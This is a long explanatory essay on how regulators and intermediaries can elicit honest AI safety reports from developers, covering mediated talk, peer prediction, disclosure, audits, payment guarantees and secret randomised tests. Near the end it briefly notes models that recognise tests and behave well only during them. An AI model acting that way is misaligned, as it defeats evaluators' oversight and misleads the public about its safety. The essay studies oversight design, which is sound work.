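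Suppose a suitable licence is worth 1 to the regulator and an unsuitable one is worth −2 or less. The regulator will then grant a licence only if it is at least two thirds sure that the licence fits. A developer wants the regulator to believe that a broad licence fits, but it also fears a message that leaves the regulator unsure, because then it gets no licence. The intermediary can therefore use such a message as its unfavourable message.

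When developers each know only their own results, an intermediary generally helps unless cheap talk can already secure one of the two broadest licences. As the consequences of granting the wrong licence become worse, the regulator demands more certainty, and an intermediary helps over a wider range of priors. That range also tends to widen as the number of possible licences increases.

### Two decisions and a third party

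An intermediary between one developer and a regulator who can only approve or refuse cannot raise the best payoff that either side could get by talking directly, even if the developer sometimes wants refusal. Whenever the developer wants approval, it will send whichever report makes approval most likely, so the chance of approval must be the same in every state where it wants approval. The same argument applies to the states where it wants refusal. The intermediary can therefore learn only which decision the developer wants. If the regulator would act on that information, the developer can supply it directly.

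The intermediary may still help a third party, such as the public. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The regulator gains 3 from approving a sound model and loses 1 from approving a faulty one. Lawsuits make the developer want a faulty model refused, so it reports honestly even without the intermediary. The regulator then approves only sound models and gains 1.5 on average. But the public loses 1 from every release, perhaps through a side effect to which the regulator gives little weight, so it loses 1/2 on average.

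An intermediary could recommend refusing all faulty models and a third of sound ones. A quarter of the models it recommended refusing would then be sound, so approving one against its advice would give the regulator 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0 on average. The regulator therefore has no reason to disobey, and the public's loss falls to 1/3. However, the regulator's payoff drops to 1, and the developer loses approvals. Neither would choose this intermediary over direct talk, so someone acting for the public, such as a legislature, would have to require it.

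The limit on two-decision cases applies when the developer only talks, and it can disappear when the developer also takes a costly step that the intermediary can see. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of a branch manager who knows whether his branch is viable. The probability that it is viable is 2/3. Head office wants to close the branch if it is not viable. The manager prefers to invest in new equipment only if the branch is viable, but he cares more about keeping the branch open.

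If head office can see whether the branch manager invests, he makes the same choice whether or not the branch is failing. Head office learns nothing, keeps the branch open and is right two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that head office hears only from a neutral middle manager, who says "fine" if the branch manager invested and says "fine" or "bad" with equal probability if he did not. The manager of a failing branch gets 2 if he invests, because the branch stays open. If he does not invest, he is equally likely to get 3 because the branch stays open or 1 because it closes. That also averages 2, so he is willing to reveal that the branch is failing by not investing. Head office then closes half the failing branches and is right five times in six.

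A developer's costly step might be paying for launch capacity or delaying other work while it repairs a safeguard. An intermediary that saw these choices and gave the regulator a deliberately blurred version could learn more than one that collected only statements. Whitmeyer proves that if the regulator has two possible decisions and cares about the step only as evidence, the best blurring is as good for the regulator as a binding promise about how it would respond to each step.

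### Mediated talk in the laboratory

These schemes are hard to use because the developer has to see why honesty is in its interest despite the chance of an unfavourable message, and the regulator has to interpret a vague message correctly. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) report what they describe as the first experiment comparing direct and mediated cheap talk.

A sender saw one of two equally likely states, s or t, and a receiver then chose an action, L, C or R. The table gives both players' payoffs from each action.

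| Receiver's action | Sender, state s | Receiver, state s | Sender, state t | Receiver, state t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 110 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| R | 60 | 100 | 130 | 90 |

The sender wants the receiver to know the state when it is s, but not when it is t. If the two talk directly, a sender in state t has a reason to lie, since admitting t gets it 10 and claiming s gets it 80. The receiver should therefore ignore what the sender says and choose R, which gives each of them 95 on average.

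The mediator was a fixed rule that always passed on a report of t but replaced a report of s with t half the time. A receiver who hears t should then put the probability of s at 1/3 and choose R. The sender does better by telling the truth in both states, getting 130 instead of an average of 105 in state t, and 85 instead of 60 in state s. If everyone plays the honest equilibrium, the sender's average payoff rises from 95 to 107.5 and the receiver's from 95 to 100.

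Passing on 70% of the s reports would do even better in theory, but it would leave the receiver indifferent between C and R after hearing t. Blume and colleagues avoided that indifference to keep the incentives clear.

The most common behaviour moved in the predicted direction. Senders gradually stopped sending different messages in the two states when they talked directly to receivers, but came to do the opposite when they used the mediator, sending a different message in each state. Payoffs were moderately higher with the mediator. It made no difference whether messages named states, recommended actions, or did one going to the mediator and the other coming from it.

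The participants still missed part of the benefit. A substantial share of senders sent the mediator the same message in both states, in the last ten rounds as well as the first ten. Receivers read too much into the messages they received. With and without the mediator, they earned less on average than if they had ignored every message and chosen R. With direct talk, they averaged less than 90, the least that R can pay. A regulator's staff would have more time and training, but they too could mistake a deliberately vague recommendation for a firm one.

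### Judging one developer by another's results

AI models from different companies tend to share weaknesses, so one developer's results are some evidence about another's model. Suppose again that each of two models is safe with probability 1/2, but that the two match (both safe or both unsafe) with probability 0.8. Each developer knows only whether its own model is safe.

The intermediary could recommend approving A's model whenever B reports that B's model is safe, and vice versa. A recommended model is safe with probability 0.8, which is high enough for the regulator to approve it. The regulator's average payoff for each model is 1/2 × 0.8 − 3/2 × 0.2 = 0.1, compared with 0 if it refused every model and 0.5 if it knew which models were safe. Neither developer gains by lying, because its report affects only the other's approval. But a developer that wanted its competitor refused would report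 that its own model was unsafe.

The intermediary cannot improve on this by also using A's report in the decision about A, because an unsafe A can always send the report that a safe A would send. If the intermediary ignored A's actual report and always treated A as having sent that one, a safe A would have the same chance of approval as before, and an unsafe A would have the same chance or a lower one. The regulator would therefore be no worse off.

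Without payments or checks, the regulator can't be more certain about A's model than the results of A's competitors would allow. With one competitor, the regulator's payoff is 2c − 1.5, where c is the probability that the two models match, so the intermediary is useless unless c is above 3/4.

More competitors help up to a point. Suppose the models match because they share a method, and each model's safety reflects the quality of that method with probability 0.89. Any two then match with probability 0.89² + 0.11², or about 0.8. If many developers reported honestly, the intermediary could work out whether the method was sound, but the safety of A's model would still not reflect the method's quality 11% of the time, so the regulator's payoff could not exceed 0.28.

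### Paying for matching reports

To learn what only A knows about its own model, the intermediary must reward honesty with something besides the approval decision. In their work on auctions in the 1980s, the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how money could do this. Someone whose private information is correlated with other people's also has private expectations about what those people will report. A bet on their reports can therefore be worth more to an honest party than to a liar.

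Suppose the regulator approves each model that its own developer reports as safe, and approval is worth G to a developer. The intermediary pays each developer M if the two reports match. If the other developer is honest, a developer with an unsafe model expects 0.8M from admitting it. If it claims that the model is safe, it gets approval but expects only 0.2M from the payment. Honesty is at least as good if

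0.8M ≥ 0.2M + G, or M ≥ G/0.6.

The payment must be at least 1.67 times the value of approval. A developer with a safe model has no reason to lie, since honesty gives it both approval and the better chance of a match. The regulator can then act on full information.

The payments need not cost anything on average. The intermediary can pay each developer G/3 when the reports match and charge it 4G/3 when they conflict. An honest developer breaks even on average, because it is paid four times as often as it is charged. A developer that lies about an unsafe model expects to lose G from these payments and charges, which cancels its gain from approval.

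For a match probability of c, the required difference between the two outcomes is G/(2c − 1).

| Probability that the results match | Smallest payment for matching reports | Break-even version: paid on a match | Break-even version: charged on a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 0 | G |
| 0.9 | 1.25G | 0.125G | 1.125G |
| 0.8 | 1.67G | 0.33G | 1.33G |
| 0.7 | 2.5G | 0.75G | 1.75G |
| 0.6 | 5G | 2G | 3G |
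| 0.55 | 10G | 4.5G | 5.5G |
| 0.5 | No payment works | – | – |

When developers' results always match, the intermediary only needs to penalize conflicting reports, and the penalty can be a refusal instead of a payment. As the correlation between results weakens, the sums at stake in the bet grow without limit, although the bet still breaks even on average.

Those sums would probably be too large in practice. If approval is worth $300 million and c is 0.8, each developer must deposit $400 million, and an honest one loses it one time in five. A small company could not afford the deposit, and a large one would want compensation for the risk. The correlation may also be much weaker. If it were only as strong as the correlation between the errors that Tieman and Markou measured, the payment would rise to about 6G for the most similar pairs of models and 12G for the least similar. Those errors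 were wrong answers to test questions, not failed safeguards, so they are only a rough guide.

The intermediary could avoid comparing reports by paying G to every developer that admits its model is unsafe. This would cost G/2 per developer on average, and the intermediary would have to know G exactly, because developers would claim unsafe models were safe if it paid too little and safe models were unsafe if it paid too much. A payment for matching reports works for any developer whose gain from approval is at most 0.6M, so the intermediary needs to know only an upper limit on that gain.

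### Scoring reports as predictions

Rewarding two developers when their reports match stops working when one result is much more common than the other. Suppose 10% of models fail a test, and when one developer's model fails, the other's fails with probability 0.4. A developer whose model failed then thinks the other's probably passed. If the other reports honestly, their reports will match with probability 0.4 if the first developer admits the failure and 0.6 if it hides it, so a larger reward gives it more reason to lie.

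*Peer prediction*, a method first proposed for collecting feedback such as product ratings, deals with this by treating each developer's report as a forecast of the other's. A report of "fail" counts as a forecast that the other developer has a 0.4 probability of reporting a failure, and a report of "pass" lowers that probability to 1/15, the chance that the other model fails when one's own has passed. The intermediary then grades the forecast with a scoring rule that gives the best average score to people who state their true beliefs.

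One such rule charges the developer K times the squared error of its forecast, where the outcome is 1 if the other developer reports a failure and 0 otherwise. A developer whose model has failed expects to pay 0.24K if it reports the failure and about 0.35K if it reports a pass. The difference of 0.11K must be at least G, so K must be at least 9G. At K = 9G, a developer that reports a pass when the other reports a failure pays 7.8G. The intermediary can return the average charge to the developers as a fixed sum without changing their incentives. In the earlier case, where safe and unsafe results were equally likely, the rule reduces to the payment for matching reports.

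The intermediary needs to know these probabilities, and the developers must agree with them. Peer prediction was designed for settings with many similar reports, from which a designer can estimate how answers are correlated. A few developers with new kinds of model provide much less data for that estimate, and a developer that thinks its model is unlike the others will value the bet differently.

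Results with more than two grades add a difficulty. Suppose safeguards can be weak, middling or strong, and a middling developer's expectations about the other's report lie exactly halfway between those of a weak and a strong developer. Any bet is then worth as much to the middling developer as the average of what it is worth to the other two. If a bet breaks even for a middling developer and loses money for a weak one posing as middling, it must make money for a strong one posing as middling. The intermediary therefore has to pay strong developers extra to report honestly. Crémer and McLean's result requires that no type's expectations be a weighted average of the other types'.

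### When uniform or familiar answers pay best

Developers' reports also match if they all give the same false one. In the example with c at 0.8 and M at 1.67G, two honest developers each expect 0.8M from the payment and G/2 from approval, a total of 1.83G. If both always report "safe", they match and get approval every time, so each receives 2.67G. Neither gains by changing its report alone, so always reporting "safe" is an equilibrium, and it is better for both developers than honesty.

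When the intermediary used only refusal to deter conflicting reports about a shared fact, developers no longer gained by all telling the same lie once the regulator ignored the advice. Payments remove that protection, because two developers that always say "safe" still collect M each time even if the regulator refuses every model, while honest ones average 0.8M.

If each developer reports on many separate tests, and a decision worth G depends on each test, the intermediary can remove the reward for giving the same answer on every test. It pays K when the two developers' reports on the same test match and deducts K when A's report on one test matches B's report on a different one. Honest reports match with probability 0.8 on the same test and 0.5 on different tests, so they earn 0.3K on average. Developers that always say "safe" match equally often in both comparisons, so they earn nothing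 from these payments. If K is above 1.67G, developers earn more by reporting honestly than by always saying "safe", even counting the extra approvals they would get from doing so.

But developers that can talk to each other can defeat this scheme by agreeing to say "safe" on odd-numbered tests and "unsafe" on even-numbered ones. Their reports then always match on the same test and match half the time on different tests. Each developer earns 0.5K, more than it would earn by reporting honestly, and the reports contain no information about safety. More elaborate payments can make honesty the only equilibrium when each developer acts alone, but they do not by themselves prevent an explicit agreement.

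Developers' reports may also match for reasons that have little to do with safety. If two developers run the same easy public test as well as harder private ones, each can best predict the other's report from the easy test. A payment for matching then encourages both to report the easy test's result and leave out what the harder tests found.

The payments work worst when a developer finds a new weakness, which is what a regulator would most want to hear about. Suppose a developer discovers an attack that breaks its safeguards and that nobody else has tried, so it expects the other developer to report "safe" with probability 0.9. At M = 1.67G, it receives 0.17G on average if it reports the attack. If it hides the attack, it receives an average payment of 1.5G and gains G from approval. The payments therefore increase its gain from hiding the attack from G to 2.33G. To encourage developers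 to report new weaknesses, the intermediary would have to reward them for evidence it can check, whether or not anyone else's report agrees.

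## Reports that can be checked

Many evaluation results are hard to fake because a log or a repeat of the test would expose an invented score. Economists call such results hard evidence, meaning that a developer can withhold but not forge them. When a developer always wants approval, the regulator learns nothing about that developer's model from its soft reports, which cannot be checked. With hard evidence, the same developer may reveal everything.

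### Why silence gives a developer away

Suppose each developer has tested its safeguards and has a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The regulator grants access equal to the score it expects, and developers always want more access. If every developer kept quiet, the regulator would expect 0.5 from each, so those with higher scores would get more access by showing them. The developers that stayed silent would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would show their scores too. The average would fall to 0.125, and so on, until a silent developer got no more access than one with the lowest possible score.

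This process is known as unravelling. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, credit it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published separate papers on it in 1981, and to earlier work by Grossman with a co-author. In the approval example it takes one step. A developer that can prove its model is safe does so, so the regulator can infer from silence that a model is unsafe. The regulator therefore gets its full-information payoff of 1/2 without a second developer or any payments.

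Unravelling stops early if disclosing a result harms the developer, for instance because a detailed test report would help attackers or competitors. If this harm is equivalent to losing 0.1 in access, developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent, because a developer at 0.2 ends up with 0.1 after disclosing, the same as the average score of those that stay silent. An intermediary that keeps the details confidential and passes on only the score can reduce this harm, so it may be useful even when nobody can lie.

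The argument also requires the regulator to assume the worst when it is told nothing, and people do this imperfectly. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) cites an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which senders could either report the truth or say nothing, and some information stayed hidden. In a similar experiment by Sheth, competition led senders to disclose more, but still not everything. The New York University students described earlier came closer to full disclosure when they could not lie and were rarely held to their plans.

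### When silence has an innocent explanation

A developer that reports no result may not have one, a point Dye made about company accounts in 1985. The regulator therefore can't assume that every silent developer has a bad result.

Let p be the probability that the developer has a result, and keep the scores uniform between 0 and 1. The developer will show any score above some cut-off t and withhold the rest. Silence then comes from two groups: developers with no result, whose models average 0.5, and developers hiding a score below t, whose models average t/2. At the cut-off, a developer must be indifferent between showing t and staying silent, so the average over both groups must equal t. This gives

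(1 − p)(1 − 2t) = pt².

With p = 1/2 the solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With p = 0.9 it is about 0.24.

| Probability that a result exists | Scores withheld | How often the regulator hears nothing | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | Below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even when 99% of developers have a result, the worst 9% of results stay hidden. Developers that really did not test also suffer, because when half of developers have a result (p = 1/2), the regulator treats them as if they had scored 0.41, although their models average 0.5.

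For AI developers, p depends on the test. A regulator can assume that a large company has run the standard tests, so staying silent about them hurts the company. The company loses very little by staying silent about an unusual attack that few people have thought of.

Whether developers gain by hiding failed tests also depends on what the regulator does when they report nothing. In the approval example, the regulator starts at a probability of 1/2 and refuses silent developers, so they gain nothing by hiding a failure. If it started at 0.8 and no more than a quarter of developers had results, it would approve silent developers, and every failed test would stay hidden. Developers therefore have more reason to withhold results when models go on sale unless the regulator objects than when they need its permission.

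If developers had to register tests before running them, the regulator would know that each registered test has a result or soon will. For those tests, p would effectively be 1 and unravelling would resume. Because developers can try tests privately before registering them, the duty must cover those trials too, and there must be some way to discover them, such as access to computing records or protection for employees who report violations.

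Requiring developers to register their tests would reduce their incentive to run them. Without registration, a developer can hide a bad result, so at p = 1/2 one that tests expects access of 0.59, while one that does not gets 0.41. If all tests were registered, both would expect 0.5, and a developer with graded access at stake would have no reason to pay for a test. A duty to register would therefore need to come with a duty to test, or with a rule that untested models get little access.

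### Picking the best of many results

A developer with many genuine results can mislead the regulator by showing only the best. If it measures the same model several times and the errors are normally distributed, the better of two scores exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the best of ten by 1.5, and the best of 27 by about 2. The regulator can subtract this average excess if it knows how many attempts there were, but otherwise it will overrate whichever developer tried most often.

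The best-documented case in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories, and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, and Google tested 10.

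To measure the benefit of this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. A summary in the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. These figures cannot both be right under the same assumptions, because the expected best score rises with the number of attempts. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11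 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows.

The overlapping margins are an answer to the charge that the site measures badly, but not to the complaint about selection, because a developer who chooses the best of several scores is exploiting chance differences. New votes on the released model correct for luck but cannot show how the unreleased variants scored. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operator's first replies did not address this. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. The policy that LMArena (2025) adopted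 that September still gives developers their private results in confidence, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not whether a model is dangerous, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often developers select among safety results. They do show that large companies will run dozens of private trials when the rules allow it. An intermediary could guard against selective reporting by asking developers how many attempts they made and by retesting the released model on fresh questions. Retesting would not help if the variants differed mainly in how well they recognise a test, because the developer would have picked the variant that does this best, and it would pass the retest too.

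If an intermediary can read only part of the evidence, it can set a higher standard for that part. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, analyse a speaker who has two independent scores between 0 and 1 but can show only one. The listener wants to accept if the scores average at least 1/2. Accepting anyone who shows a score above 1/2 leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time, because speakers show their better score. Requiring a score of at least 2/3 reduces the error rate to one in six, and no other rule does better.

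### When the regulator's promises add nothing

When developers chose their own tests, the regulator gained a great deal by promising in advance how it would respond. If developers already hold evidence that can be checked, such promises may not help the regulator at all.

Hart and colleagues illustrate this with a salary negotiation, but the example also fits a regulator setting access on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of all developers have no test result, and the right level for them is 60. A quarter have passed a test and should get 90, and a quarter have failed it and should get 30. Without any promises, developers that passed show their result and get 90. The others say nothing and get 50, the average right level for that group.

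The regulator might hope to do better by promising leniency to developers that admit a failure. To draw out an admission, it would have to give them at least as much access as it gives silent developers. But a developer that failed should get less than one that never tested, so treating it better would move the regulator further from the right level for at least one of them. The best promise gives both groups 50, which is what happens without a promise. (The calculation leaves out what one developer's failure tells the regulator about other developers' models. That could justify some leniency.)

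Hart and colleagues prove that this holds generally under certain conditions:

- The developer wants more access whatever its evidence.
- The regulator has one best level in mind, given what it believes, and likes other levels less the further they are from it.
- A developer can show all its evidence or only part of it.
- Developers lean slightly towards the whole truth, revealing everything when hiding something would gain them nothing, and occasionally revealing everything anyway.

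The last condition rules out a bad equilibrium. Suppose a few developers have passed one test and failed another, and could show only the pass. A regulator might then suspect that anyone who shows a pass is hiding a failure, and grant so little access that nobody shows any results. If some developers with a clean record always come forward, that suspicion is mistaken and the equilibrium cannot hold. Hart and colleagues conclude that a decision maker should be free to draw adverse inferences from silence, and they question legal rules that forbid it.

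For yes-or-no decisions, Glazer and Rubinstein reach a similar result without that condition. If the number of states is finite, there is always at least one equilibrium in which the listener is willing to follow the error-minimising rule after hearing the evidence. In one of their examples, five independent tests each come out favourable with probability 1/2, and the listener wants to accept if at least three are favourable, but the speaker can show only two. Accepting any two favourable results gives the wrong answer in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The listener can reduce the errors to 4 cases by dividing the tests into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring two favourable results from the same group. A speaker with at least three favourable results can always meet this requirement. The listener has no reason to relax the rule later, because a speaker who shows one favourable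 result from each group has no other favourable results.

With three possible decisions, commitment can matter again. In another example adapted from Glazer and Rubinstein, 40% of models suit a broad licence and 60% a narrow one. The regulator gains 1 from granting the right licence, loses 1 from granting the wrong one and gets 0 from refusing. Developers prefer a broad licence to a narrow one and a narrow one to none. Only developers whose models suit a narrow licence have a document that proves it. If the regulator could promise to refuse anyone without the document, every developer that had it would produce it, and the regulator would average 0.6. Without that promise, developers would hide the document, because if they all produced it, the regulator would want to give a broad licence to any developer that showed nothing. The regulator's average would then drop to 0.2. Hart and colleagues'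 second condition fails in this example because the regulator would rather refuse a licence than grant one that is a step too narrow.

Soft reports, which cannot be checked, are different because the regulator can conclude nothing from what a developer leaves out. Comparing two developers' claims worked only because the intermediary had committed to a particular response if their reports conflicted. When results can be checked, a binding rule matters less than it does for soft reports, and the intermediary needs more skill in judging whether a document is genuine and complete.

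### Audits

Someone has to establish that a result is genuine, and checking costs money. Suppose a false report earns a developer G, an audit takes place with probability a, and the penalty for a lie is F. Lying does not pay if

aF > G.

If approval is worth $300 million and auditors check one report in ten, the penalty for a false report must exceed $3 billion to deter lying. If the audit comes before the approval, a developer caught lying also loses the approval, so a penalty of $2.7 billion is enough. These figures roughly double if auditors recognise only half of the false reports they examine.

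Payments for matching reports required deposits of a similar size, but an honest developer lost its deposit one time in five. Under an audit, an honest developer loses nothing as long as the auditors make no false accusations. Audits also work when developers' results are unrelated, and they remove the incentive to coordinate lies, because a false report is just as risky when a competitor has told the same lie. Their weakness is that a company can lose no more than it owns, so deterring a firm worth $500 million that could gain $300 million by lying requires an audit probability above 60%.

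Audits need the auditor to commit to them in advance, while hard evidence often works without commitment. If the threat of an audit makes every report honest, each audit wastes money, and the auditor will be tempted to stop. Suppose the regulator loses 3 from approving an unsafe model and 0.15 from each audit. A regulator free to decide each time will audit only if at least 5% of favourable reports are false, so some developers must be lying in equilibrium. A budget or law that fixes the number of audits in advance avoids this.

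An auditor can save money by checking only favourable reports, because no developer in the approval example would falsely call its own model unsafe. The economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman extended this idea in 2014 to an organisation that has one prize to give, such as a government contract, and can verify any candidate's claim at a cost. The best scheme names a favoured candidate in advance. That candidate wins without a check unless another candidate's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a threshold. In that case, the organisation checks the strongest claim and awards the prize if the claim is true. The scheme suits a purchase better than a licence, because a regulator can approve every developer that qualifies.

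The auditor should keep the developer from predicting which claim in a report it will check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a listener who can check only one of two facts. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards against both biological misuse and hacking hold. If the auditor always tests the biological safeguards, the claim about hacking is worthless, because the developer could lie about it without being caught. If the auditor instead picks one claim at random after hearing the report, it has a 50% chance of catching a lie about either. Random checking thus leads the developer to reveal more than the auditor verifies.

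Penalties for lying can do little good if lying remains profitable. In the experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted the answer "positive", the other "negative", and each paid a charge proportional to the size of its lie. A fully revealing equilibrium existed with either one sender or two. Adding the second sender did not make decisions more accurate on average, and it roughly doubled total spending on misreporting.

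### Payments that depend on what happens later

Some facts that nobody can check at the time of approval become clear afterwards. A developer could therefore promise to pay a penalty if the regulator approves its model and the model proves unsafe. In the approval example, any penalty above 1 makes the developer prefer refusal for an unsafe model, so it can report honestly and never has to pay. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies such promises by either side, made before anyone knows the facts. The money can go to the other side or to an outsider, and the paper calls paying an outsider "burning" the money.

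A guarantee makes honesty possible but does not ensure it, because the regulator may still expect worthless reports and ignore them. The worst possible outcome depends on the order in which the parties make their promises. Geffner measures outcomes by the sum of the two sides' payoffs, minus any money burned.

| Who promises first | Lowest total in equilibrium | Does an equilibrium with the highest possible total always exist? |
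|---|---|---|
| Developer | Equal to that of the best fixed decision | No |
| Regulator | Can be lower than with no promises and no useful reports | Yes |
| Both at once | Can be lower than with no promises and no useful reports | No |

When the developer moves first, it can secure a minimum for itself by compensating the regulator for the best fixed decision, so the total cannot fall below that decision's value. When the regulator moves first, it can attach large penalties to outcomes it does not intend to reach, so the developer finds the alternatives unattractive and follows the efficient plan.

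The total payoff is a poor measure of public safety, as one of Geffner's own examples shows. A model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the developer gains 4 from approval either way. The regulator gains 4 from approving a safe model and 2 from refusing an unsafe one. Without promises, the regulator approves everything, and the developer averages 4 and the regulator 2, a total of 6. If both simultaneously promise to burn money whenever an unsafe model is approved, the developer reports honestly and the averages become 2 and 3. The regulator now makes the right decision every time, but the total falls to 5 because the developer loses its profit from unsafe models.

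A regulator should also insist on seeing the exact terms of a guarantee. Suppose the developer announces a lottery over guarantees and privately learns which one it has drawn. Geffner proves that, if the developer can only burn money, its best payoff is the same as under Bayesian persuasion. In the approval example, the developer would draw a real guarantee two thirds of the time and an empty one otherwise. A third of unsafe models would again be approved, and the regulator's average payoff would fall from 1/2 to 0.

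These results assume that the truth about a model's safety always becomes known. If an unsafe model is discovered only one time in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain from approval. A developer may also be bankrupt by the time the penalty is due, most likely after the kind of accident that the guarantee was meant to prevent. Penalties would have to go to victims or a public fund, because paying the regulator directly for an approval that went wrong would look too much like a bribe.

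### Private tests chosen at random

An intermediary that runs the tests itself does not need to check whether developers reported their scores honestly. But developers may still prepare for the test instead of making their models safer. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether secrecy can prevent this when the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter.

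In this model, the evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds its AI system, and then the evaluator chooses the tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out some relevant tasks, the developer has no reason to work on those, and the resulting system can fall short of the best one for society. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret collection, the developer does best by maximising the system's average performance over all the tasks the developer thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

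How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Let μ be the true importance of each task and π the probability that the developer gives to each task's being drawn. Truong and colleagues prove that

shortfall ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π).

The shortfall is the difference in average performance, weighted by importance, between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. B is the largest gap between any two models on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If four kinds of risk are equally important (25% each), but the developer thinks their chances of being tested are 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%, the distance is 0.1 and the shortfall is at most 0.4B. Since the shortfall cannot exceed B, the bound adds no information once the distance reaches 0.25. A developer that correctly guesses how narrow the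 evaluator's collection is will prepare for that collection.

Repeated use gives the secret away. If the developer sees k tasks in each of t rounds, and its beliefs were perfect to begin with, the bound becomes

shortfall ≤ 4B × kt/(kt + n),

where n is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and eight per round, the guarantee is empty after 17 rounds. With one task per round it lasts for 133, but a score based on a single task is very noisy. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep correcting the gaps in their collection, using incident reports and audits of what it covers. In their simulation, built from questions in a standard knowledge test, the developer's work drifted steadily further from what mattered when the evaluator made no corrections. With regular corrections, the drift peaked and then shrank. They acknowledge that adding tasks is slow in practice and that secret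 tests are harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

There is some evidence that training on leaked test data raises a model's scores. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the gain may not carry over to votes by real users, because the related test has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect of keeping benchmarks private in a market with six developers and 13 benchmarks. Doing so narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to be tested, since the outcome depends partly on how the simulation was built.

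### What a genuine result leaves open

An audit can establish that a developer ran a test, reported the authentic score and left out no other attempts. The score may still not measure danger, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Unravelling leads developers to disclose their scores, but this tells the regulator only what the developers know, which may be very little. Random private tests cover only risks that someone has thought of, and neither the evaluator nor the developer prepares for the rest.

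Bad news about a model's safety is also easier to prove than good news. A working jailbreak is hard evidence, because the regulator can repeat it. A failure to find one shows only that a particular team did not succeed in the time it had, and an outsider cannot easily judge how hard the team tried. The unravelling argument assumes that developers with safe models can prove they are safe, so that silence counts against the others. If developers can prove only failures, those with safe models have nothing conclusive to show and those with unsafe models keep quiet, so the regulator cannot tell them apart by what they report. It must then get hard evidence from someone who gains by finding failures, such as a competitor or a tester paid for each weakness found.

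## Rivalry between developers

A developer that gains from exposing a rival's failures also gains from exaggerating them. Its reports can affect whether its own model wins approval, and also what its rivals must do, what they believe and how fast they work.

### Three reasons to misreport

The first table gives developer A's payoff from decisions on its own model and on B's. As in the earlier example of rivals testing each other's models, A gains 1 if its own model is approved and loses 0.2 if B's is approved.

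| | B approved | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| A approved | 0.8 | 1 |
| A refused | −0.2 | 0 |

Developer A wants its own model approved whatever happens to developer B, so it reports that its model is safe. If a report affects only B, A says whatever makes the regulator more likely to refuse B's model.

Some reports affect both developers' models. Suppose both models would otherwise win approval, and a warning about a shared weakness would certainly block B's approval and would block A's with probability x. A gains 0.2 − x by giving the warning. A therefore gives it if x is below 0.2 and keeps quiet if x is above 0.2, whether or not the weakness is real.

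A developer may also want the regulator to impose rules that burden a competitor. Suppose the regulator is considering whether to require a fix that developer A has already installed. Developer B would have to spend 5 to install it and would lose customers worth 2 to A.

| | Fix required | Fix not required |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | 2 | 0 |
| B's payoff | −7 | 0 |

These payoffs are the same whether the weakness is serious or trivial, so A always calls it serious and B always calls it trivial. An intermediary that cannot check either claim must give the same advice in both cases, as it does whenever two developers always want opposite decisions.

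The third motive concerns progress. How A gains by misleading B about its capabilities depends on how B would react.

| B's reaction if it thinks A is far ahead | A's payoff if B thinks A is far ahead | A's payoff if B thinks they are level |
|---|---|---|
| B gives up | 3 | 1 |
| B works faster | 0 | 1 |

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), argues that competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut corners on safety. Publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and often makes it safer when luck matters more. A developer may exaggerate its progress if it expects a rival to compete less in response, and hide it if it expects the rival to cut corners.

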